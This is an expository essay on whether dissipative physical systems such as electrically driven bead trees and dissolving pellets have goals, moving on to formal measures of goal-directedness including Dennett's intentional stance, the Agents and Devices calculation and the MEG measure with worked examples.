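In *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres wide, into a 15-centimetre dish of viscous oil. The dish contained a grounded metal ring, and a second electrode hung about 4 centimetres above the oil. At 15 to 30 kilovolts, charge from the upper electrode collects on the oil and the beads. The electric field makes one side of each bead positive and the other negative, so neighbouring beads attract one another and link into strings. When a string touches the ring, charge can flow along it to ground and the current rises sharply. The string becomes the trunk of a "tree" with swaying branches. The tree falls apart if the experimenters turn off the voltage, so it is a dissipative structure.

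Kondepudi and colleagues tracked the entropy production of the dish:

Σ = VI/T

V is the voltage, I the current and T the temperature. At 26,000 volts, 50 microamps and 295 kelvin, the dish turns 1.3 watts into heat and produces entropy at a rate Σ of 0.0044 watts per kelvin. Repeated runs at about 26 kilovolts gave trees of very different shapes, but Σ always ended up at nearly the same value.

The trees also moved. The experimenters placed the upper electrode off-centre and used two plastic gates to confine the foot of a tree to a stretch of the ring where it drew less current. The tree moved back and forth between the gates. When they opened one, it moved along the ring to a place where it drew more current. Tilting the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds shifted a tree, which returned to its usual place once the dish was level. When part of the ring had a highly resistive coating, a tree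 moved to the edge of the coating and then backed away. If someone broke off a branch, the loose beads reattached, sometimes in a new arrangement, and Σ returned to its earlier value.

Longer trees carry more current. Twenty beads produced more entropy in a single tree than in ten pairs, and repeated tilting tended to turn short trees into longer ones.

A marble also returns to the bottom of its bowl, but it does not need to get there to stay intact. A bead tree needs current, because the flow of charge sustains the forces that hold it together. It therefore moves towards something it needs, as a bacterium does. However, the tree between the gates drew less current and still held together, so the experiment does not show that moving to where it could draw more current helped it to last.

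### What moves the trees

One might expect a tree to settle as close to the upper electrode as it can get, where the current is highest. Instead it swings from side to side, in some trials for as long as eight hours. De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, explained this by depletion. The tip of the tree drains charge from the oil around it faster than the electrode replaces it. The charge is soon denser to one side, and electric forces pull the tip that way, while charge builds up again in the place it has left. Their computer model follows a single bead along a line:

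acceleration = −β × velocity + μ × (gradient of the field) + q × (field)

In this equation, β is the drag of the oil, q is the bead's charge and μ measures how strongly its two sides are charged. The equation has no term for total current or entropy production. The simulated bead still swings as the tree does, and it swings faster when the voltage parameter is increased. It also moves off fast when it is released after being held by a magnet, because charge has built up elsewhere in the meantime. Real trees did the same, reaching a peak speed of 8.3 millimetres per second just after release, compared with 6.8 in ordinary swings.

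De Bari and colleagues argue that the swinging also fits a tendency to produce more entropy. They compared swinging trees with trees that a magnet held still near the electrode. After they subtracted the current that reached the ring by other routes and scaled the rest to a maximum of 1, it averaged 0.51 for swinging trees and 0.35 for trees held still. Swinging therefore made a large difference to the tree's own contribution, but that contribution is small. They quote an earlier measurement of about 0.2 microamps, on top of the 10.5 that flowed without a tree. If those figures apply to this experiment, swinging raised the entropy production of the whole dish by less than 1%.

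In *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures*, De Bari, Paxton and colleagues (2021) looked for a kind of compensation seen in speech. If a device tugs on a speaker's jaw so that the lower lip cannot rise, the upper lip moves further and completes the sound. The experimenters set up two five-bead trees about 2 centimetres apart and used a magnet to hold one away from the electrode. On average, the tip of the other tree moved half a millimetre closer to the electrode, the amplitude of its swings grew from 7.7 to 8.2 millimetres and it drew more current. The held tree was taking less charge from the oil that the two trees shared, which left more for the other. "Compensation" is a fair description of this result, but a basin with two drains behaves similarly, since blocking one drain makes more water leave through the other.

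### Pellets that flock

The pellets consist of benzoquinone, a solid that dissolves slowly in water and lowers the water's surface tension. When a pellet dissolves unevenly, the water surface pulls harder on one side than the other, and the pellet slides. In *A thermodynamic analysis of end-directed particle flocking in chemical systems*, De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2022) analysed videos of 4 to 15 pellets in a 9-centimetre dish of salt water. Some pellets were round discs 3 millimetres wide, and others were jagged fragments of larger discs. In the 15-pellet dishes, an average of 6.7 discs were alone at any time, compared with only 1.1 fragments. The fragments gathered into flocks, sometimes of more than ten.

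*Particle Flock Motion at Air-Water Interface Driven by Interfacial Free Energy Foraging* describes an experiment in which flocks crossed through a gate in the water surface to the side with slightly higher surface tension. Higher tension suggests less dissolved benzoquinone, so pellets should dissolve faster there. The rate of dissolving is proportional to how far the water is from saturation, so water at a quarter of saturation dissolves a pellet one and a half times as fast as water at half. The thermodynamic force behind the process is also greater in the less saturated water. Entropy production is the rate multiplied by the force, so it is greater too. In their 2020 review, Kondepudi and colleagues add that flocks swim towards a warm probe and away from a cold one. If one pellet contains iron, a magnet that can at most slightly bias a single pellet can draw the whole flock and keep it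 there.

Whether flocking itself raises entropy production is less clear. An earlier comparison had found that flocking fragments dissolved faster than discs that did not flock. De Bari and colleagues concede that this "lacks an appropriate control condition", because it does not compare flocking with non-flocking in pellets of the same shape. Sharp edges may dissolve quickly whether or not the pellets flock. The researchers turned to free energy instead, and in their model of flocks that merge and split, it fell most when irregular pellets formed large flocks. But they had fitted the model's rates to the filmed flocks, so some of this agreement results from the fitting. In simulations of a different system, *Entropy production in non-reciprocal polar active mixtures* (2025) reports almost no entropy production per particle in the flocking state, measured from the statistics of the motion.

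### A simulated protocell

A simulation allows a cleaner test, because its makers can calculate the entropy production of each reaction. De Bari, Kondepudi and Dixon (2022), in *Foraging Dynamics and Entropy Production in a Simulated Proto-Cell*, modelled a droplet that swims along a line through fuel, with the most fuel in the middle. An oscillating chemical reaction inside the droplet consumes the fuel and affects the droplet's speed. Its velocity is

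v = C × (slope of the fuel concentration) × (speed set by the reaction)

where C is a constant. The slope is positive when there is more fuel to the right and negative when there is more to the left, so the droplet always heads for more fuel. Its food-seeking is an assumption of the model and cannot count as evidence that such behaviour emerges by itself.

The simulation tested whether the droplet's stable behaviour is also the one that produces the most entropy. With little fuel, the droplet rests at the peak. Above a certain fuel level, it uses up the fuel near it and starts to swing from side to side, much like a bead tree. De Bari and colleagues compared free droplets with droplets pinned at the peak, with 20 noisy runs of each kind at each of 20 fuel levels, or 800 runs in all. The pinned droplets produced more entropy at every level at which the free ones swung. The team had expected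 the swinging droplets to produce more, since swinging was the stable behaviour.

They then moved the droplet along a fixed path and varied the timing of its swings relative to its fuel intake. At 12 of the 13 fuel levels, some timings made a swinging droplet produce more entropy than a pinned one. The free droplet's timing resulted from its reaction rates and how it depleted the fuel, and nothing in the model adjusted the timing to raise entropy production.

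### Minimum and maximum entropy production

The expectation that failed in the protocell comes from a disputed principle, and an older, better-established principle is nearly its opposite. Ilya Prigogine, a founder of the theory of dissipative structures, showed that when a system is close enough to equilibrium for flows to be proportional to the forces driving them, its steady state has the lowest entropy production that the constraints allow.

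Consider a mixture of two gases in a sealed vessel with one warm end and one cool end. The temperature difference drives heat through the gas, and it also pushes one of the gases towards one end. A difference in composition builds up until it pushes back just as hard. Write X₁ for the force due to temperature and X₂ for the force due to composition, and choose simple numbers for the coefficients:

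heat flow J₁ = 2X₁ + X₂

matter flow J₂ = X₁ + X₂

Each force affects the other's flow with the same coefficient, here 1. This symmetry is Onsager's reciprocal relation, which holds close to equilibrium. Multiplying each flow by its force and adding gives the entropy production:

σ = 2X₁² + 2X₁X₂ + X₂²

If the plates at the two ends keep X₁ at 1, σ is 2 when the gases are evenly mixed and X₂ is 0. As the gases separate, X₂ falls to −1, where the matter flow stops and σ is 1. No other value of X₂ gives a lower σ, so σ is at its minimum in the steady state.

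According to the maximum entropy production principle, systems out of equilibrium tend towards the processes and states that produce entropy fastest. Kondepudi and colleagues call it a hypothesis that holds for many systems but not all, and give an ordinary resistor as a counterexample. Suppose a resistor on a 10-volt supply carries 1 amp at 300 kelvin. It produces entropy at a rate of 10 × 1/300, or 0.033 watts per kelvin. The current warms the resistor, which raises its resistance and reduces the current. At 350 kelvin and 0.8 amps, the rate is 10 × 0.8/350, or 0.023 watts per kelvin. Including the entropy produced as heat passes into a room at 300 kelvin raises the second figure to 0.027, which is still lower than the first.

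Whether entropy production rises or falls as the resistor warms depends on the power supply. At 350 kelvin this resistor has a resistance of 12.5 ohms. If the supply held the current at 1 amp instead of the voltage at 10 volts, the resistor would give off 12.5 watts at that temperature and produce entropy at 0.036 watts per kelvin, more than at the start. It would be odd to conclude that the resistor aims for less entropy production with one supply and more with the other.

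Whether a structure maximises dissipation can also depend on what counts as part of the system. *Self-Assembled Wiggling Nano-Structures and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production* describes carbon nanotubes in a fluid, wired in series with a resistor. The nanotubes arranged themselves so that the fluid dissipated close to the greatest possible power. With a 10-volt supply and a 10-ohm resistor, for example, the fluid would dissipate the most power, 2.5 watts, when its own resistance was also 10 ohms. The fluid and resistor together would then dissipate 5 watts, but they would dissipate 10 if the fluid's resistance fell to zero. The nanotubes therefore bring dissipation close to its maximum only if the system excludes the resistor.

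Descriptions of the bead trees differ in the same way. Kondepudi and colleagues note that earlier experimenters, who used hundreds of smaller beads in a similar dish, described the system as evolving towards minimum dissipation.

Organisms do not fit the maximum principle well either. *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the logic of biological evolution* points out that cells turn nutrients into cell components so efficiently that, in glucose metabolism for example, they produce only slightly more entropy than the second law requires. A mouse short of food can go into torpor, letting its body cool and its metabolism slow, and a thermostat turns the boiler off when the room is warm enough. If having a goal meant moving towards higher entropy production, the start of convection would count as goal-seeking, while the mouse and the thermostat would be moving away from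 their goals.

### Systems with nothing to descend

Under Prigogine's principle, a system near equilibrium moves towards lower entropy production, as a ball rolls downhill. This can fail once flows are no longer proportional to forces. If the matter flow in the gas example gains a cubic term, so that J₂ = X₁ + X₂ + X₂³, and X₁ is held at 1, the matter flow stops when X₂ reaches −0.68, but entropy production is lowest at −0.59. As the gases separate, entropy production therefore falls to its minimum and then rises again before the system settles.

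Cycles are a more basic obstacle. A swinging tree keeps returning to the same position with nearly the same charge around it. Any quantity that depends only on the state of the dish must then return to the same value, so it cannot fall throughout the cycle. Entropy production rises as the tip nears the electrode and falls as the tip swings away. De Bari and colleagues answer that a maximum principle could apply to the average over many swings. That is a coherent claim about which cycle a tree will settle into, but no force pushes the tree up or down that average. In the 2015 paper, Kondepudi and colleagues likewise say that entropy production has no associated potential, meaning a quantity whose slope would give the motion.

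Some systems far from equilibrium have a quantity that falls as they settle, as the simulated gas did when convection began. No general method exists for finding one, and its absence is not evidence that a system has a goal. The swing of a clock's pendulum also lacks such a quantity, because it repeats in cycles.

### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England has tried to explain lifelike order without assuming that anything reaches a maximum. He calls his idea dissipative adaptation. It starts from an exact result about a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T. For any path the system can take,

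P(path) / P(reverse path) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the system gives off along the way, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A rearrangement that gives off 5kT of heat is 148 times as likely as its exact reversal. At 10kT the factor is about 22,000.

Now suppose something drives the system, such as regular shaking or a beam of light. Particles whose arrangement happens to absorb this energy well can jump over barriers that would otherwise hold them in place. If they then give off the energy as heat, they are unlikely to jump back. After many such jumps, the arrangement of the particles reflects the energy they have absorbed in the past.

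The same result gives the relative odds of two outcomes, j and k, that the system could reach from one starting state:

P(j)/P(k) = e^(−(E_j − E_k)/kT) × (r_j/r_k) × (⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩_k / ⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩_j)

E is the energy of an outcome, r is the chance of returning from it to the start if the drive runs in reverse, and W is the work the system absorbs on the way to the outcome. The angle brackets stand for an average over all routes to that outcome. If j and k have equal energies and equal chances of return, and every route to j absorbs 3kT while every route to k absorbs 1kT, then j is e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

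The formula is exact, but it does not imply that the system will favour whatever absorbs most. The energies and the chances of return are rarely equal, and either difference can outweigh the effect of the work absorbed. The average also depends mostly on the routes that absorb the least, so a few that absorb a great deal make little difference. De Bari and colleagues cite two simulations that England co-authored, one of networks of springs with two stable lengths and one of particles that make and break chemical bonds, and report that such driven systems can settle into states that either maximise or minimise entropy production. Minimising makes sense because a system stays in its arrangement once it stops absorbing the energy that would shake it loose.

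A structure can have a history of absorbing energy without having that as a goal. When a singer's note shatters a wine glass, the glass absorbs the sound because it resonates with it, and the shards lie where they do because of that energy. The shards no longer resonate with the note, and nobody would say that they were trying to absorb it. For absorbing energy to be a structure's goal, the structure would also need some tendency to restore its intake when the supply changed. England's derivation does not guarantee this tendency. If the drive changes, the particles start jumping with new probabilities, and the formula applies whether the result supplies the structure with energy or breaks it.

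### Intrinsic ends

Kondepudi and colleagues see the beads and pellets as a missing link in a continuum that probably runs from non-living dissipative structures to organisms. They hold that machines are a fundamentally different class, because a machine gets its function from the engineer who designs it or the person who uses it. They argue that a bead tree's function is intrinsic, because it is the direction in which the tree develops by itself. Loose beads are interchangeable, but once a tree has formed, the beads at its tips collect charge and the ones further down pass it on, although nobody assigned them these roles. A list of the parts and their positions is also not enough to build a working tree, because if someone lays out beads in the shape of one and turns on the voltage, currents in the oil may carry them into a different shape.

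A continuum is plausible, since life presumably arose from chemistry that was only partly lifelike, but goals need not exist all the way along it or begin as early as the bead trees. It is also hard to say exactly what a tree's intrinsic end would be, because at a fixed voltage and temperature, drawing more current, lowering the resistance and producing more entropy are the same thing. In 2015, Kondepudi and colleagues acknowledged that they could equally have used current or resistance, and that they chose entropy production because it applies to all systems out of equilibrium. A mouse's goal is easier to identify, because an experimenter can move the food and see whether the mouse goes to the food or to the place where it usually is.

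Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, doubt that ends make any difference in theories of this kind. They propose a "participation criterion", which requires that measurement could in principle distinguish end-directed behaviour from behaviour that is not end-directed. Their main targets are Rod Swenson's law of maximum entropy production and Terrence Deacon's autogen, a model of simple self-maintaining chemistry. They mention the beads only in passing, but their objection applies to the beads too. With only electric forces and drag, the charge-depletion model reproduces the swinging, the effect of the voltage and the jump after release. Calling the tree "end-directed" would not change any of the model's predictions.

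One could reply that a complete model of the mouse's neurons and muscles would also predict its path to the food without mentioning goals. Froese and colleagues want to maintain that the mouse has goals, so they suggest that goals affect the body in ways that physiology alone cannot fully predict. They expect these effects to appear as bursts of extra randomness and faster entropy production. They call the thermodynamic part of the idea speculative, and it would be very hard to confirm, because unexplained randomness in a brain may only mean that the model of the brain left something out. Their criterion is too strict if it rules out every goal that has a full physical explanation.

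The same paper's second argument, that organisms can turn down their own dissipation, is more useful and does not depend on unexplained randomness. An animal that always used energy as fast as it could would soon exhaust its reserves and die, so animals have to restrain some of the processes that keep them alive. Nothing in the bead experiments shows a tree restraining its own dissipation.

### A dish with a limited supply

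An experiment could test for this difference. As long as the power supply keeps the voltage constant, drawing more current does not deplete a tree's energy supply. If the dish ran on a limited store of charge instead, a tree that simply followed electric forces would drain the store as fast as those forces allowed, and would then fall apart. The current would drop in any case as the voltage fell, so the experimenters would need to compare it with a model that contained only forces and drag. If trees drew clearly less current than the model predicted when the store ran low, and lasted longer as a result, the claim that they seek what sustains them would have predicted something that the model did not. Organisms can use less energy when supplies run low. The mouse goes into torpor, and some bacteria form dormant spores.

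Detours are another possible sign of energy-seeking. De Bari and colleagues mention that trees can cross areas with little charge to reach areas with more, which their model does not yet reproduce. This observation looks the most like foraging, but electric forces act at a distance, so a strong enough pull from the far side could draw a tree across. A more telling test would be to put the most charge somewhere harmful, such as where violent currents in the oil break trees up, and see whether trees come to avoid that place.

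A single bacterium might not do much better, because bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that they cannot use as food. But if the attraction is harmful, bacteria with slightly different receptors leave more descendants, and the population can lose the attraction over many generations. Bead trees have no descendants to inherit a different response, so the next tree to form would respond as the last one did.

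## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

A model with only electric forces and drag predicts how a bead tree swings, and adding the assumption that the tree seeks energy does not improve the prediction. Assuming that a mouse wants food, however, does help to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has goals to the extent that treating it as having them predicts its behaviour. Computer scientists have since turned this criterion into formulas, but *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on AI safety, still asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, if it has any.

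### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. In the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics to trace the signals through its circuits. In the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works properly. In the intentional stance, one works out the best move, given the rules of chess, the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to play it. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for anyone to predict from their circuits or their code. The choice of stance is practical, so the same person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent and the physical stance as its repairman.

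People predict animals this way all the time. If a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain. Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when we have reason to think a system is well designed for its situation, and when the physical and design stances are impractical. Signs of natural selection on a distant planet would be reason enough to think its inhabitants were well designed, however strange they looked.

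Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) sets out the procedure in more detail. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this procedure is a believer in the fullest sense. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counted such systems as intentional "whatever their innards" might be.

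Goals are still objective on this view. Dennett holds that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that an observer can discern it only by trying out the strategy and seeing how well it works. He contrasts this with astrology. If horoscopes predicted some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none.

The intentional strategy works on a great many things, however. Dennett applied it to clams, thermostats, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even lightning. An electrician helped him understand how to protect his water pump by explaining that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. If any useful prediction is enough, lightning meets the criterion, and it would be hard to exclude the convection cell.

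The word "voluminously" could exclude lightning. Assuming that lightning "wants" to reach the ground yields a few predictions about its path, whereas assuming that a mouse wants cheese yields a great many, because that desire combines with everything the mouse can see, smell and remember. A stricter test would compare the intentional stance with the other stances. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a passage in which Dennett described some computers as systems that the intentional stance predicts not just successfully but "most efficiently". On that reading, lightning is presumably excluded because physics predicts its behaviour more efficiently than a goal does. Dennett's remarks about good design could also exclude lightning, but they concern how a system came about, and the formal versions of his idea are mostly based on behaviour rather than history.

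### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They assume a system that receives an input and gives an output at each step. A device is a system described directly by its input-output rule, and an agent is one described by the function it optimises. The observer starts with a stock of possible devices and a stock of possible agents, and gives each one a weight according to how plausible it is beforehand. M_d is the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices assign to the observed outputs, and M_g is the same average for the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

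P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire would not explain the stone's parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description ("start heating if it is too cold") and the goal-based one ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a go-playing program, is clearly better described as an agent. It plays well even without searching through possible moves, and a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short.

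The same reasoning extends to the other test systems.

| Test system | Description as a device | Description as an agent | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Accelerates down the slope | Wants to reach the bottom | Device, which also gives the speed |
| Convection cell | Turns over above a critical temperature difference | Wants to carry heat upwards faster | Device; the goal wrongly predicts rolls below the threshold |
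| Candle flame | Burns while it has wax and oxygen | Wants to keep burning | Device; the goal wrongly predicts that it will save wax |
| Thermostat | Heats when the room is too cold | Wants the room at 20 °C | About equal |
| Bacterium | Tumbles less while sugar is increasing | Wants sugar | Close |
| Mouse | A very long list of reflexes | Wants food and safety | Agent |
| Training run | Moves each weight down the slope of the error | Wants a low error | Device for each step, agent for the end result |
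| Trained network | A huge list of weights | Wants to win at go | Agent |

This ordering is sensible, and it treats the convection cell as people usually do. But it ranks the trained network among the clearest agents, which conflicts with earlier definitions. Flint denied that a fixed network is an optimising system, and Kagan and colleagues denied that a system with a fixed rule can have agency. The short description "it wants to win" also predicts a particular move only if the observer can work out which moves are good, so someone who cannot play go would learn little from it.

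The weights are hard to choose. The most general option that Orseau and colleagues consider is to write each description as a computer program and halve its weight for every extra bit of length, so that a program 10 bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much. But a device program can contain a general-purpose planner and a goal, and it then behaves as an agent would. Describing an agent as a device therefore lengthens the program by at most the length of the planner, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour "agent".

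They also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. This penalty counts planning time against devices but not against agents, so almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of a utility function twice, although the theory doesn't require a factor of two.

### Ten moves in a straight line

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device's move depends on the kind of cell ahead and the direction of its last move. Six kinds of cell and four directions give 24 contexts, and about 10¹⁴ possible rule tables. Each agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route to it.

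When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured "device" by more than 200 million to 1. They also clearly favoured "device" when it followed the walls, turning whenever it met one. A path straight to the magenta balloon favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1. A roundabout path to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of the 36 needed, favoured "agent" even more strongly, by about 98,000 to 1, because the longer path provided more evidence. A hundred random moves favoured "device" by only about 12 to 1, since neither kind of description predicted them well.

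On one path, the triangle headed for a balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to another. When the researchers assumed that agents could have only one goal, the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of "device". When they allowed agents to switch goals, the odds for the same path became about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of "agent".

A small case shows how the choice of devices matters too. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves to the right towards a balloon, and each is the only best move for that goal. An agent makes a wrong move with some probability ε, and because the observer does not know ε, Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. For *n* correct moves in a row, the average is

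∫ (1 − ε)ⁿ dε = 1/(n + 1)

For ten moves this is 1/11. With four possible goals of equal weight, M_g is 1/44, or 0.0227, since the other three balloons add almost nothing.

Suppose also that the cell ahead is always empty and the last move was always to the right, so that all ten moves fall in one context. In each context, a device has an unknown probability for each of the four moves, and the formula averages over all of these. For *n* identical moves, it gives

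M_d = 3! n! / (n + 3)! = 6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

For ten moves this is 6/1,716, or 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.0227/(0.0227 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

The same figures apply to a ball that rolls ten cells along a straight gutter with a balloon at its lowest point. The toy version of the method would classify the ball as an agent, although Orseau and colleagues use a stone as their example of a device. A longer gutter makes this error worse by raising the probability that the ball is classed as an agent. The other three balloons affect the result over short distances. If every move is wrong for each of them, the probability is 0.50 after one move, 0.58 after three and 0.998 after a hundred. The agent hypothesis has only one unknown, the rate of mistakes, whereas the device hypothesis requires a separate estimate of the probability of each of the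 four moves.

The probability that the same ten moves came from an agent depends on which devices the observer considers. With the tables, it is 87%. If the devices are instead four simple rules ("always go right", "always go left" and so on), each with the same kind of occasional mistake as the agents, M_d is also 1/44 and the probability is 50%, however long the gutter is. If the observer knows which way the gutter slopes and allows only the device that rolls that way, M_d is 1/11 and the probability falls to 20%.

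Orseau and colleagues would accept this, because they call their result a subjective probability that depends on what the observer already knows. One could try to remove the dependence by always including the best available physics among the devices, but then the mouse could be classified as a device along with the ball. Dennett accepts that the physical stance works in principle for everything, so an observer with enough computing power could predict the mouse from its neurons. The mouse still counts as an agent only if the observer also considers the effort of making the prediction.

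### A goal for every rule

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) pairs any system that has inputs and outputs with an imagined environment in which "success" may occur at each step. The system behaves optimally if no other policy would give a higher chance of at least one success. The imagined environment does not have to resemble the real one, because it represents the beliefs and goals attributed to the system.

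They proved that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some environment of this kind. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. For a ball, this would be a world that rewards only rolling downhill exactly as balls do. A policy that involves chance cannot be the only optimal one, because each deterministic policy it mixes would do just as well.

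McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) add in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that the result casts doubt on whether the method proposed by Orseau and colleagues can distinguish agents from non-agents.

The theorem defeats any definition that requires only that some goal fit the behaviour. It is less damaging to the weighted calculation, because the contrived goal has to repeat the whole rule of behaviour and so is no shorter than a description of the device. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a goal would ever be a useful explanation, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another. They suspect that limits on a system's memory and computation will help. For now, only the penalty on complicated goals separates the mouse from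 the ball, and that penalty depends on the language in which the observer writes the descriptions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, dispense with rival devices and compare the goal with pure chance. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or right at random. They use a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. The position of the cheese influences the direction the mouse takes, and both determine whether it gets the cheese. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, works as follows:

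1. Choose a variable to treat as a decision and a utility function for it to optimise. Here the decision is the mouse's direction, and the utility is +1 with cheese and −1 without.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour. The score is the margin by which it beats a guess that gives every option the same probability.

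For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

MEG = max E[ln p(decision | situation) − ln(1/n)]

Here *p* ranges over the policies from the second step, and E is the average over the mouse's actual behaviour. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Using the most random policies avoids assuming that only perfect optimisers have goals, or assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.

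In the mouse's case, these policies choose each direction with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where *u* is the utility and β measures how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it picks the better option more reliably. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and ½, and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess it is ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

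The maximum is higher when a system makes more decisions, because more decisions can provide more evidence. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative sign.

They also proved two other properties that such a measure should have. First, multiplying the utility function by a constant, or adding one to it, doesn't change the score. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utility of cheese would raise the average log-probability for the always-successful mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although nothing about the mouse had changed. MEG avoids this by refitting β for each utility function. Second, the score is zero whenever the decision has no influence on the utility, so nothing can count as pursuing an outcome it cannot affect.

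MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind carries it one square further up than it intended. It receives 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. The best policy for a goal of one square scored 37.8 nats. When they widened the goal to two, three and four squares, the scores were 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The general fall makes sense because a wider goal is easier to reach, and doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, but the score rose between three squares and four.

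When the researchers used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for all four goals. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like pursuit of a narrower, harder goal. The search is not guaranteed to find the best utility function, and for the one-square goal it gave a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual reward.

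Mistakes lowered the score sharply. A policy that strayed from the best move a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the actual reward, and one that strayed half the time scored 0.2. This is probably because MEG's model of an imperfect agent assumes that serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones, whereas these policies were as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless error. A system that usually heads for its goal can therefore score low because its mistakes don't fit the model.

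The choice of variables matters even more. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the utility function can refer to the policy's own actions, since the "goal" can simply be to act that way. This is the same contrived goal that McGregor and colleagues describe. MEG avoids it only if the researcher chooses target variables that exclude the actions. But if those variables leave out something the system pursues, its score will be misleadingly low. The researcher must also be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so observation alone is not enough.

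### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, put MEG through three variations on the mouse example.

When the grid contains no cheese, no policy is better at getting cheese than wandering at random, so every policy scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so a mouse that craves cheese and a mouse that is indifferent to it score the same. The cat waiting at a mousehole from which nothing emerges raises a similar problem. MacDermott and colleagues reasonably answer that the score measures evidence of a goal, so a score of zero does not show that the goal is absent. Testing whether the mouse wants cheese requires a grid that contains some.

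If the cheese is put back and the mouse is replaced with a stone, the stone's random behaviour is identical to its best behaviour, because it cannot move. Here a score of zero seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the rule about causal influence may already deal with this case.

In their last variation, the mouse returns and a black hole replaces the cheese. Whichever way the mouse goes, it ends up in the black hole. They say that whether the causal-influence rule applies depends on how one formalises the mouse's choices. The score is zero even if the model includes an arrow from the mouse's direction to its fate, because all policies achieve the same utility. The most random policy that achieves it is to choose at random, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than a random guess. But they are right that the formalisation matters. If the model also records when the mouse arrives,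 a mouse that takes the shortest path can score above zero for arriving early.

A ball in a steep valley resembles the black hole case. If the "decision" is the direction of the first push and the target is coming to rest at the bottom, the ball scores zero because it gets there whichever way it is pushed. The more reliably a system reaches the same outcome whatever it does at first, the lower its MEG score for that outcome. Under Flint's definition, the same reliability counts towards being an optimiser.

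Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a later measure could handle the stone and the black hole by taking ability into account. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well an agent does with how well it could do if it made full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. This measure doesn't penalise a mouse for a poor sense of smell. If the mouse can detect the right direction only 80% of the time, it scores 1 by going to the cheese 80% of the time. The stone, however, can't be scored, because its best possible performance is the same as random performance.

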